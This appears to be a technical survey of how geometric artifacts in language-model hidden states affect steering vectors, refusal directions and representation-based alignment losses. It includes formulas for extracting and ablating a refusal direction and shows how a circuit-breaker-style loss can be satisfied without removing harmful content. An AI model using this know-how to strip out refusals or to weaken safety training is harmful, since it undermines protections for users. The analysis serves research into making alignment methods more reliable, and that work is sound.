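# Geometric artifacts in language-model hidden states and their effect on steering vectors and representation-based alignment losses

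## Hidden states, directions and the three suspected distortions

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and computes on them to predict the next word. Researchers can read and change these lists while the model runs. A concept such as honesty, sentiment or refusal often seems to correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Many methods in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, now rely on such directions to monitor, steer or train a model.

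Hidden states also have regularities that may have little to do with any concept. They tend to point the same way, a few of their numbers are enormous, and a text's position in the space depends on which of its words one averages. If these regularities affect the directions, a vector labeled "refusal" may partly track sentence length or punctuation.

### From tokens to a direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose standard design Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table gives each token a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer computes a change for every token and adds it to what is already there:

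$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

A token's hidden state after layer $\ell$ is the vector $h_\ell$. The function $F_\ell$ contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The model rescales the hidden state to a fixed length before passing it to either block, so the block receives its direction but not its size. This is one reason to analyze hidden states by their direction.

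The usual measure of how far two vectors $u$ and $v$ agree in direction is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

A prompt of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at every layer, so anyone who wants one vector per text needs a rule for combining them. This rule is called pooling, and it is usually an average over a chosen set of positions $P$:

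$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} h_t$$

If only the last token is used, $P$ has one member. Its hidden state can still contain information from the whole prompt, because attention can carry information forward from earlier tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) extracts a refusal direction with two choices of $P$: the formatting tokens that follow the user's message, and every token of the model's written reasoning.

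The simplest way to get from hidden states to a concept is the difference of means. For refusal, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, run a set of malicious instructions and a set of benign ones through the model, keep the hidden state at the final token of each, and average within each set. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the two averages,

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad r = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

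The vector $r$ has length one and keeps only the direction.

### Reading, adding and training

The same $r$ can serve three purposes. The first is as a probe, to detect a concept in a new text. One computes the projection $r \cdot h$, which measures how far the hidden state $h$ lies along $r$, and compares it with a threshold. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this for sentiment, using a difference of means from templated film reviews to score tokens from ordinary web text. For the most extreme 0.1% of scores at either end, the sign of the projection agreed with GPT-4's positive or negative label 80% of the time.

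As a steering vector, $r$ goes into the hidden states while the model writes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) induces refusal with

$$h' = h + \alpha r, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

and removes the direction with $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength.

A direction-based loss uses $r$ during training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. To try to prevent this, Du and colleagues record each training token's projection onto $r$ before fine-tuning and penalise any later change in it. A mild penalty preserved more refusals without hurting the new task, while a strong one preserved still more but reduced task performance. If a loss depends on $h$ only through $r \cdot h$, its gradient with respect to $h$ is a multiple of $r$, so anything $r$ contains besides refusal also enters the training signal.

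### Crowding, extreme coordinates and pooling

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of hidden states over directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the mean cosine similarity between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if all directions were equally common. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. This hides differences between hidden states. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second coordinates, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the first coordinate they share is much larger.

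An outlier dimension is a coordinate with extreme values or variance on most inputs. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls such coordinates rogue dimensions and reports one in the final layer of XLNet with a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about zero. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, which counts a coordinate only if, on at least half of the inputs, its value is among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. In the last layer of pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates meet this rule.

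A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in only a few coordinates and only at particular tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that coordinates 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B spike at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest value is about 2,600, in a hidden state whose median magnitude is 0.2. Sun and colleagues found no coordinate in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B that had massive activations and was also an outlier dimension.

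Pooling differs from the other suspected distortions because the researcher chooses it, but it can still change the geometry drastically. *Lost in State Space* (2026) fed ten unrelated sentences to Mamba, a model that uses a running state instead of attention. The final states had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.9999, while mean pooling gave 0.453. Averaging has its own bias, though. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2024) cites earlier work in which the average of a text's word vectors loses the order of the words but retains information about the text's length.

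Researchers have proposed four main corrections, all of them older than steering vectors:

- Centring subtracts the mean hidden state $\mu$ from every hidden state. The toy vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine drops from 0.98 to −1.
- Standardising centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation, so that no single coordinate dominates through sheer scale.
- Top-component removal projects out the few directions that carry most of the variance; Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, suggest removing about one direction per hundred coordinates after centring.
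- Whitening multiplies the centred hidden state by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and leaves every direction with equal variance and no correlation; *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies a version of it to sentence vectors.

Removing or shrinking the strongest directions makes sense only if they hold something other than the concept. Mu and Viswanath had some reason to do this, because the top two directions in their word vectors tracked word frequency. But their vectors were static, with one per word regardless of context. Removing the strongest directions would also remove a concept that accounts for much of the variance.

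### Three links

For a geometric artifact to spoil a steering vector or a loss, three things have to be true:

1. The artifact exists in the hidden states.
2. It enters the vector or the gradient.
3. It changes behaviour.

Statistics of the hidden states, such as mean cosine similarity, are enough to show that an artifact exists. Showing that it enters a steering vector requires examining the vector itself, for example by computing how much of its length lies in the outlier dimensions. Showing that it affects behaviour requires an experiment that compares the model's output with and without the artifact.

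A distortion in the hidden states may not appear in the steering vector, because subtraction removes anything common to both contrast sets. In the toy vectors, the shared 10 cancels and the difference is (0, 2). Timkey and van Schijndel make a similar point about cosine similarity. A coordinate with a large constant value pushes the average cosine towards 1 without affecting which pairs are more similar. A coordinate that varies widely around zero barely changes the average, but it can determine the ranking of pairs almost alone. High anisotropy is therefore a poor guide to what a comparison between texts will pick up.

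A roughly constant activation can still vary enough to affect a comparison between contrast sets. Sun and colleagues report that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141, which is under 6% of the mean. But if hidden states were taken at a token with such an activation, using 100 texts in each contrast set, chance alone would typically leave a difference of about 20 between the two sets' means in that coordinate, a hundred times the median magnitude.

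A distortion that enters a steering vector or loss may still not affect the model's behaviour, because later computation may make little use of the affected coordinates. Two studies suggest that a coordinate's size does not determine its importance. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions hardly changed. But when Macocco and colleagues zeroed last-layer outlier dimensions in eight newer models, accuracy fell clearly in six.

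*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason for caution about geometry. If a layer computes $y = Wh$, replacing $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $D$, leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the cosines between hidden states. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, such a replacement shifted pairwise cosines by 0.13 on average without changing any predictions. The argument applies only partly to transformers, because their blocks first rescale each hidden state by its length, and an arbitrary $D$ would disturb that step. The argument does apply at the output, where the rescaled final vector goes straight into a linear layer.

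Large shifts along a direction can be misleading in the same way. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a "happy" vector shifted projections in Gemma-3 by 7,591, far more than in other models. Gemma-3 was also the most anisotropic model, with nearly all hidden-state vectors pointing the same way whatever the input. The paper warns against treating the large shift as evidence of a stronger emotion representation.

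A vector that steers well is not necessarily free of artifacts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds, in two models and for five traits, that many geometrically distinct vectors have the same behavioural effect, so successful steering does not show which concept a vector represents. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama2-7B chat from seven prompt formats. The formats steered about equally well, but the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour was as low as 0.07, which shows that an effective vector can still depend heavily on the prompt format.

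### Artifact or confound

A geometric artifact is a property of the model's space. For example, the XLNet coordinate with a mean of 180 will appear in almost any collection of text. A confound comes from the contrast data and is anything other than the intended concept, such as topic, that differs between the two sets. It would still distort a difference of means in a perfectly even space.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors for ten concepts built from data with a natural mix of topics and from deliberately skewed data, in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. On the skewed data, a vector computed by subtracting the overall mean had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on the steering benchmark AxBench fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting out the topic direction, which was known from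 the labels, raised the score to 0.583. The model was the same throughout, so the skewed data caused the drop, yet a projection repaired it. The success of a geometric correction is therefore weak evidence that the original problem was geometric.

Confounds in published directions are less obvious. Du and colleagues contrast malicious instructions with benign ones, so their refusal direction also separates harmful subjects from harmless ones. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this confound by following each of 520 harmful prompts once with a templated refusal and once with a compliant reply. But they read the hidden state at the end of the reply, so the direction may partly reflect the template's wording, and they then penalise movement along that direction during training. They correct for anisotropy with a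 whitened cosine when they compare this direction with one for reasoning, but whitening cannot separate the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse.

Artifacts and confounds can also amplify each other. Suppose one contrast set has texts of 50 tokens, the other has texts of 100, and pooling averages all tokens. A single activation of 2,557 in one coordinate contributes about 51 to the average of a short text and 26 to that of a long one. The difference of means then has a component of about 25 in that coordinate that is unrelated to the concept. Using texts of equal length would remove this component, as would excluding the token with the large activation from the average.

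However, a pooling rule that skips punctuation to avoid massive activations may also leave out part of the concept. Tigges and colleagues found that models collect information about the sentiment of a clause at its commas and full stops. Deleting the sentiment direction everywhere removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews, and deleting it at commas alone removed 36%.

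## What the algebra predicts for cosine losses and mean differences

We can answer part of the question before any experiment by using the formula for a steering vector or a loss to work out which properties of the hidden states affect it and which cancel.

### A cosine loss on crowded states

Write a hidden state as $h = m + s$, where $m$ is the part that all texts share and $s$ is specific to one text. Suppose the two parts are at right angles, with $\|m\|^2 = 9$ and $\|s\|^2 = 1$. If two texts are unrelated, their specific parts are at right angles to each other, and if they are opposites, one specific part is the negative of the other:

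$$\cos_{\text{unrelated}} = \frac{9 + 0}{10} = 0.9, \qquad \cos_{\text{opposite}} = \frac{9 - 1}{10} = 0.8$$

Some losses drive the cosine between a state and its original value to zero. Circuit breakers, a training method meant to stop models from completing harmful text, use a loss of this kind. A new state $h' = am + bs$ is at right angles to the old one when $9a + b = 0$. One solution is $a = -1/9$ and $b = 1$. The shared part becomes $-m/9$ and the text-specific part is unchanged, so the loss reaches its target without removing anything that distinguishes this text from others. Another solution, $a = 1/9$ and $b = -1$, reverses the text-specific part and gives the same loss. Reversing $s$ and leaving $m$ unchanged would only lower the cosine to 0.8.

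The algebra shows only what the loss permits. Training changes weights, and the weights that produce $m$ are also used for other texts. If a second loss term keeps the hidden states of harmless texts fixed, the model would have to change $m$ for some texts and not for others.

Centring still lets a shift in the mean lower the loss unless the mean is recomputed from the current states. Subtracting the original $m$ from both the old state and the altered one gives $s$ and $-\tfrac{10}{9}m + s$, whose cosine is 0.29, so the loss falls from 1 to 0.29 even though $s$ is unchanged. If the altered state is instead centred with a mean recomputed from the altered states, both centred states equal $s$ and the cosine stays at 1.

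### The gradient of a cosine loss

Let $\hat h$ and $\hat t$ be the unit vectors along a hidden state $h$ and a fixed target $t$, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Differentiating $h \cdot \hat t / \|h\|$ by the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_h \cos\varphi = \frac{\hat t}{\|h\|} - \frac{(h \cdot \hat t)\,h}{\|h\|^3} = \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(\hat t - \cos\varphi\,\hat h\right)$$

The bracket is the part of $\hat t$ perpendicular to $h$. Its length is $\sin\varphi$, so the gradient has length $\sin\varphi / \|h\|$. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) work out the consequences for networks that learn from unlabelled data by giving related inputs similar embeddings.

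The gradient of a cosine loss is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A loss that compares a state with its own original value starts with identical vectors, so the cosine term has no effect until something else, such as another loss term or numerical noise, moves the state.

The gradient also shrinks as the state gets longer. For two vectors of equal length $\rho$, Draganov and colleagues prove that one step with learning rate $\gamma$ raises the cosine by less than $2\gamma\sin^2\varphi/\rho^2$, so making the vectors ten times as long can slow learning by a factor of a hundred. A state with 4,096 coordinates of about 0.2 has a length of about 13. A single massive activation of 2,557, the average size of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, makes it about 200 times as long. At equal angles, the gradient of a cosine loss would then be about 200 times smaller for that token than for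 its neighbours.

Because the gradient is at right angles to the state, a step along it can only lengthen the state. Draganov and colleagues call this a catch-22, because training is fast only when the vectors are short, but it also makes them longer. Their proof covers steps applied directly to the vector. In a language model, each step changes weights that many tokens share, so the states are likely, but not certain, to grow.

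*Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gradient for language models. Its loss pulls together the hidden states of several correct solutions to one mathematics problem at the token just before the answer, where the mean cosine is about 0.84. The paper avoids the answer tokens, where the mean cosine exceeds 0.9, because it considers the gradients there too weak to matter. However, the formula gives no sharp boundary at 0.9. The factor $\sin\varphi$ is 0.54 at a cosine of 0.84, 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

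The formula also shows how much depends on which weights training can change. For two unrelated texts in the example above, the gradient on the first state is proportional to

$$h_2 - 0.9\,h_1 = 0.1\,m + s_2 - 0.9\,s_1$$

Only about 5% of the squared length of the gradient on each state lies along $m$. But if the model can only change a bias, a vector it adds to every state, the gradients on the two states add up to $0.2\,m + 0.1\,(s_1 + s_2)$, and 95% of the sum's squared length lies along $m$. The same loss on the same texts can therefore act mainly on the text-specific parts or on the shared one, depending on what the model can change.

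### What a difference of means cancels

A steering vector built by subtraction has no such problem with the shared part. Subtract any vector $b$ from every hidden state, and

$$(\mu_+ - b) - (\mu_- - b) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Centring both contrast sets by the same vector therefore leaves the difference of their means unchanged, however strong the anisotropy. That difference can still point partly along $m$, but only if the two sets have different average components along $m$.

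Centring does matter when the vector is a single raw state or the mean of one class. In the example, 90% of a raw state's squared length comes from $m$, so adding it to another state mostly adds what that state already has. Subtracting an overall mean repairs this for a class mean. If a fraction $\pi$ of the texts is positive and the overall mean comes from the same two sets, then

$$\mu_+ - \left[\pi\mu_+ + (1-\pi)\mu_-\right] = (1-\pi)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

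which has the same direction as the difference of means. An overall mean from some other collection of text would bring in whatever separates that collection from the contrast sets.

### Sampling error and pairing

What varies from text to text cancels only on average. Suppose the concept shifts one coordinate by 1, and a second coordinate, unrelated to the concept, has a standard deviation of 50. With $n$ texts in each class, chance leaves a typical difference between the two class means in the second coordinate of

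$$50\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 100 texts per class, this error is about 7. The estimated vector is roughly (1, 7), and its cosine with the true direction (1, 0) is 0.14. With 10,000 texts per class, the error falls to 0.7 and the cosine rises to about 0.82. Reaching 0.99 would take about 250,000 texts per class. In a real hidden state, every coordinate adds some error. The expected squared length of the total error is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)/n$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $\mathrm{tr}$ sums the coordinates' variances. A few high-variance coordinates can account for most of that sum.

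Pairing attacks the same error without more data. Write two versions of each text that differ only in the concept, and the unrelated coordinate will take similar values in both. If those values have correlation $\rho$, the error becomes

$$50\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, 100 pairs estimate the mean difference as precisely as 10,000 unpaired texts per class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contains a measured example, though for training gradients rather than a steering vector. It compares the effects of two training datasets on the same test items. The difference, divided by its standard deviation, was 0.502 when the paper paired the measurements by item and 0.080 when it treated the two sets as independent. If both sets had the same spread, the correlation between them was about 0.99.

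Most steering methods learn from paired samples, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences between the hidden states at the last token. The subject and sentence frame are the same in both versions, so they cancel. But the last token is "happy" or "sad" itself, so any other difference between those words, such as how common they are, appears in every pair and remains in the average.

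The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the benefit of paired texts comes from writing them in pairs. Matching existing texts one to one and averaging their differences would give the same vector as before. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) gets a different vector by matching each positive hidden state to its nearest negative one by cosine distance and letting several positives share a negative. This gives more weight to negatives that resemble the positive set. It may also shrink the concept's component in the vector, because the nearest negative state tends to be close along the concept's direction too.

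### Large coordinates in other constructions

High-variance coordinates affect the principal component of a set of vectors, the direction along which they vary most, much more than they affect the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the principal component is the second coordinate, which is at right angles to the concept, and more data would only make this clearer. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) discusses an ideal case in which every positive state equals its negative partner plus one constant vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, but the differences do not vary, so they have no principal component once centred. In a test on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, the mean difference gave higher accuracy than two methods based on principal components for every behaviour. For refusal, it reached 90%, compared with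 64% and 66% for the other two.

Im and Li also prove that the mean difference is the best constant shift from negative to positive states, in the sense that it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

The proof is to set the derivative to zero, which gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$. The guarantee covers only distances between hidden states, not behaviour, and it also holds when the two sets differ by a confound.

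Squared error gives large coordinates extra weight in training too. Suppose a loss penalises the squared distance between a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates and a target, and the gap is 100 in one coordinate and 1 in each of the others. That single coordinate supplies

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 4095} \approx 71\%$$

of the loss. If the target is the state's own original value, a large constant coordinate is present on both sides and cancels. It does not cancel when the target is unrelated to the original state, as in RMU, an unlearning method that pulls hidden states towards a random vector.

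A projection penalty like that of Du and colleagues depends only on how far a state has moved along the refusal direction $r$, so a constant offset cancels here too. But if $r$ is the noisy vector from 100 unpaired texts, about 98% of its squared length lies in the unrelated coordinate, and the penalty mostly penalizes changes in that coordinate.

### Why reading and writing can need different vectors

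A good probe should separate the classes without reacting to the variation within them. The Fisher discriminant is the direction $w$ that does this best by one standard measure, the squared gap between the class means along $w$ divided by the variance within the classes. With $\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-$,

$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_W w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero makes $\Sigma_W w$ proportional to $\Delta\mu$, so

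$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

For example, two coordinates might have variance 1 and correlation 0.9 within each class, with the concept shifting only the first, so that $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. The discriminant is then proportional to $(1, -0.9)$. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but subtracting most of it removes noise that the two coordinates share. If the classes are Gaussian, this raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the mean difference to 0.95. However, adding $(1, -0.9)$ to a hidden state would also lower the second coordinate by 0.9, although its average is the same in texts with and without the concept.

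An identity leads back from the probe to the mean difference. The covariance of all the hidden states together is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying it by $w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ gives

$$\Sigma_h w = \Delta\mu + \pi(1-\pi)\,(w \cdot \Delta\mu)\,\Delta\mu$$

Both terms are multiples of $\Delta\mu$, so the result points along it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this identity to explain why a direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly: the discriminant is a filter for reading the concept, while the mean difference is the displacement between the classes. In the paper's experiments, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were.

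The discriminant is also hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for several thousand coordinates has no inverse when it comes from fewer texts than coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula gives the discriminant only if $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse. Otherwise it gives the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes, which depends heavily on the sample. The value of $\lambda$ also has to suit the model, because the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

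The research group EleutherAI offers a separate argument for writing with the mean difference. It showed that removing all linearly readable information about a two-valued concept requires neutralising the mean-difference direction, and that this is also enough. When the label $z$ of each text (0 or 1) is available, the erasure formula in EleutherAI's follow-up post reduces to

$$x' = x - (z - \pi)\,\Delta\mu$$

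The edit subtracts $(1-\pi)\Delta\mu$ from the hidden states of positive texts and adds $\pi\Delta\mu$ to those of negative texts, so the two class means coincide. EleutherAI also argues that the mean difference is the best direction for additive edits in the worst case. These results, like Im and Li's theorem, take the labels as given, so edits based on them would erase or add a confound along with the concept.

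### What steering can reveal about a direction

If one vector steers well, others may do so too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* bases this claim on a linear approximation. Let $o$ be the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, and let the Jacobian $J$ be the matrix of their rates of change with respect to the hidden state. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

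$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Such vectors $v_0$ make up the null space of $J$, which has dimension $d - r$ for a hidden state with $d$ coordinates and a Jacobian of rank $r$. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates, no test of the output can reveal a steering vector's third coordinate.

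The algebra is sound, but it applies only if $J$ has a nontrivial null space. A language model has more possible tokens than hidden coordinates, so $J$ can have full rank, in which case every direction has some effect on the output. The paper relies on an effective rank that ignores small singular values, so the directions it treats as null have a weak effect rather than none. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so more prompts would narrow the choice of vectors unless their Jacobians all share the same null space. The paper considers a shared null space likely but does not prove it.

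Its main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each built from 50 contrast pairs. It added random unit vectors orthogonal to each steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. The average effect size (Cohen's $d$) was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which effects are conventionally considered negligible. With 50 random directions per trait, the average rose to between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama. A second experiment compared the mean difference with a principal component. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the effect sizes between them stayed below 0.27.

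These small differences have more than one possible explanation. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors that point largely in opposite directions (cosine −0.54) gave similar scores. Both may steer equally well, or neither may move sentiment much. The result also fits poorly with the large advantage Im and Li found for the mean difference over principal components.

The added vectors were not in the null space, because a null-space vector would not have changed the logits at all. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. The paper points out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the logits even more, with ratios between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. But a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, because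 two vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart.

The estimates of the null space's size are no more reliable. They come from the covariance of hidden states over 200 prompts, which shows where states vary, not which changes affect the output. The paper acknowledges that it did not verify the link between the two. With one state per prompt, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 199, so more than 90% of the dimensions would look empty in any model of this size. The experiments do support the weaker claim that a steering vector can contain a large extra component that changes the output without changing the score for the intended trait. A geometric artifact could therefore go unnoticed in a steering test.

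### Arbitrary angles

Cosine similarity also has an identification problem. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender models that predict users' choices from dot products between user vectors and item vectors. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 in every user vector and dividing it by 10 in every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. In one case in the paper, a rescaling that preserves the predictions makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

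The problem depends on how training penalises large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, every rescaling is equally good. If it applies to each set separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and rotation does not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of meaning. One remedy they suggest is training directly on cosine similarity.

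*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies by developing that remedy. If training keeps every item vector at length one, arbitrary rescaling is generally ruled out because it would break that constraint. Normalising after training does not help, because the scaling has already changed the angles.

The proof has a gap, because a rescaling can stretch one coordinate and shrink another while leaving every vector's length unchanged. For example, the item vectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at one but raises the cosine to 0.5. Such coincidences don't occur with many items in varied positions, so the conclusion holds in most practical cases.

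Bouhsine concedes that the original warning still applies to models trained without the constraint. These include ordinary language models, whose training rewards correct next-token predictions, not particular angles between hidden states. Their internal normalisation limits the freedom to rescale but does not remove it everywhere, as Cain's argument about the output layer shows. A cosine loss added in later training starts from whatever angles the earlier training produced.

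The effect of rescaling also depends on whether a vector is used for probing or steering. If an invertible matrix $D$ turns every state $h$ into $Dh$, and the next layer compensates, the mean difference becomes $D\Delta\mu$. Adding it gives $D(h + \Delta\mu)$, so steering with it has the same effect as before. The discriminant becomes $D^{-1\top}w$, and its score is still $w \cdot h$. But using the mean difference as a probe gives $D\Delta\mu \cdot Dh$, which depends on $D$. The effect of steering with the discriminant also depends on $D$.

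The table shows how a constant offset, a high-variance coordinate unrelated to the concept, and a confound can enter each construction.

| Construction | Constant offset | Unrelated high-variance coordinate | Confound in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | Enters in full | Enters with that text's value | All of the text's other content enters |
| Difference of means | Cancels | Enters as sampling error; more texts or pairing reduce it | Enters |
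| Principal component | Cancels if the states are centred; can dominate otherwise | Can determine the whole direction | Enters if it causes much of the variance |
| Discriminant | Cancels | Shrinks if the covariance estimate is good | Enters if it helps to separate the sets |
| Cosine loss | Raises all cosines; changing it can satisfy the loss | Can dominate the angle | Enters through the choice of texts or target |
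| Squared-error loss | Cancels if the target is the original state; enters otherwise | Enters in proportion to the squared gap | Enters through the choice of texts or target |
| Projection penalty | Cancels if the loss penalises only changes | Enters as far as the direction contains it | Enters as far as the direction contains it |

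## Measurements of how embeddings crowd together and what this does to cosine similarity

Embeddings are vectors that represent a word or a whole text. The first measurements of them did not distinguish between a constant offset and a high-variance coordinate. The offset raises all cosine similarities together, while the coordinate changes which texts look alike.

### Mean cosine as a baseline

Ethayarajh set out to learn how much a word's vector changes with its context. The models were ELMo, a recurrent network; BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions; and GPT-2. The main measure was self-similarity, the average cosine between the vectors of one word in different sentences. In a crowded space any two words have a high cosine, so Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline estimated from 1,000 randomly sampled words in the same layer:

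$$\text{adjusted self-similarity} = \text{self-similarity} - \text{mean cosine of random words}$$

In GPT-2, the baseline was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply towards 1 in layer 12. BERT's second-to-last layer was much more crowded than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, showed no crowding. Ethayarajh inferred that crowding is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it.

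Subtracting the baseline corrects the level of the cosines but leaves their range compressed. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so the adjusted value cannot exceed 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.99, a word with the same vector in every sentence would score only 0.01. Ethayarajh reports that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific, but the baseline there is so close to 1 that no adjusted score can be far above zero. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 minus the baseline would restore the range.

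### Cosine similarity by coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so one can compute how much each coordinate adds. For vectors $u$ and $v$, coordinate $i$ contributes

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In word2vec and GloVe, two older models with one fixed vector per word, no coordinate accounted for much more than a tenth of the mean cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%. The crowding in GPT-2 and XLNet therefore lies almost entirely along a few axes.

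A coordinate that supplies a large share of the mean cosine could still be a harmless offset, adding about the same amount to every cosine. To check, they deleted the largest contributors and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the remaining coordinates could explain. Deleting a constant offset would leave this figure near 100%. Deleting one coordinate cut it to 5% in BERT's layer 11 and to 3% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate supplied 76% of the mean cosine, but deleting it left 82% of the variance explained, so it acted largely as an offset. Deleting the top three left 23%. In the fixed word vectors, the figure stayed at 93% or higher after five deletions.

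The dominant coordinates vary strongly with surface statistics. In all four transformers, they take unusual values at full stops, at the first position, or at both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), the first tokens of different texts have a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens are. For tokens at other positions, the mean is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

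Timkey and van Schijndel then tested four corrections on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the pairs' ranking by cosine with their ranking by human rating. Standardising worked best and improved nearly every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone was enough in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also have very high variance. Removing the top seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one worked better in RoBERTa, but no number gave a significant improvement in GPT-2. Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardising.

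After standardisation, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. The last layers still encoded word meaning, but raw cosine similarity did not reveal it, so earlier studies had concluded that it was lost.

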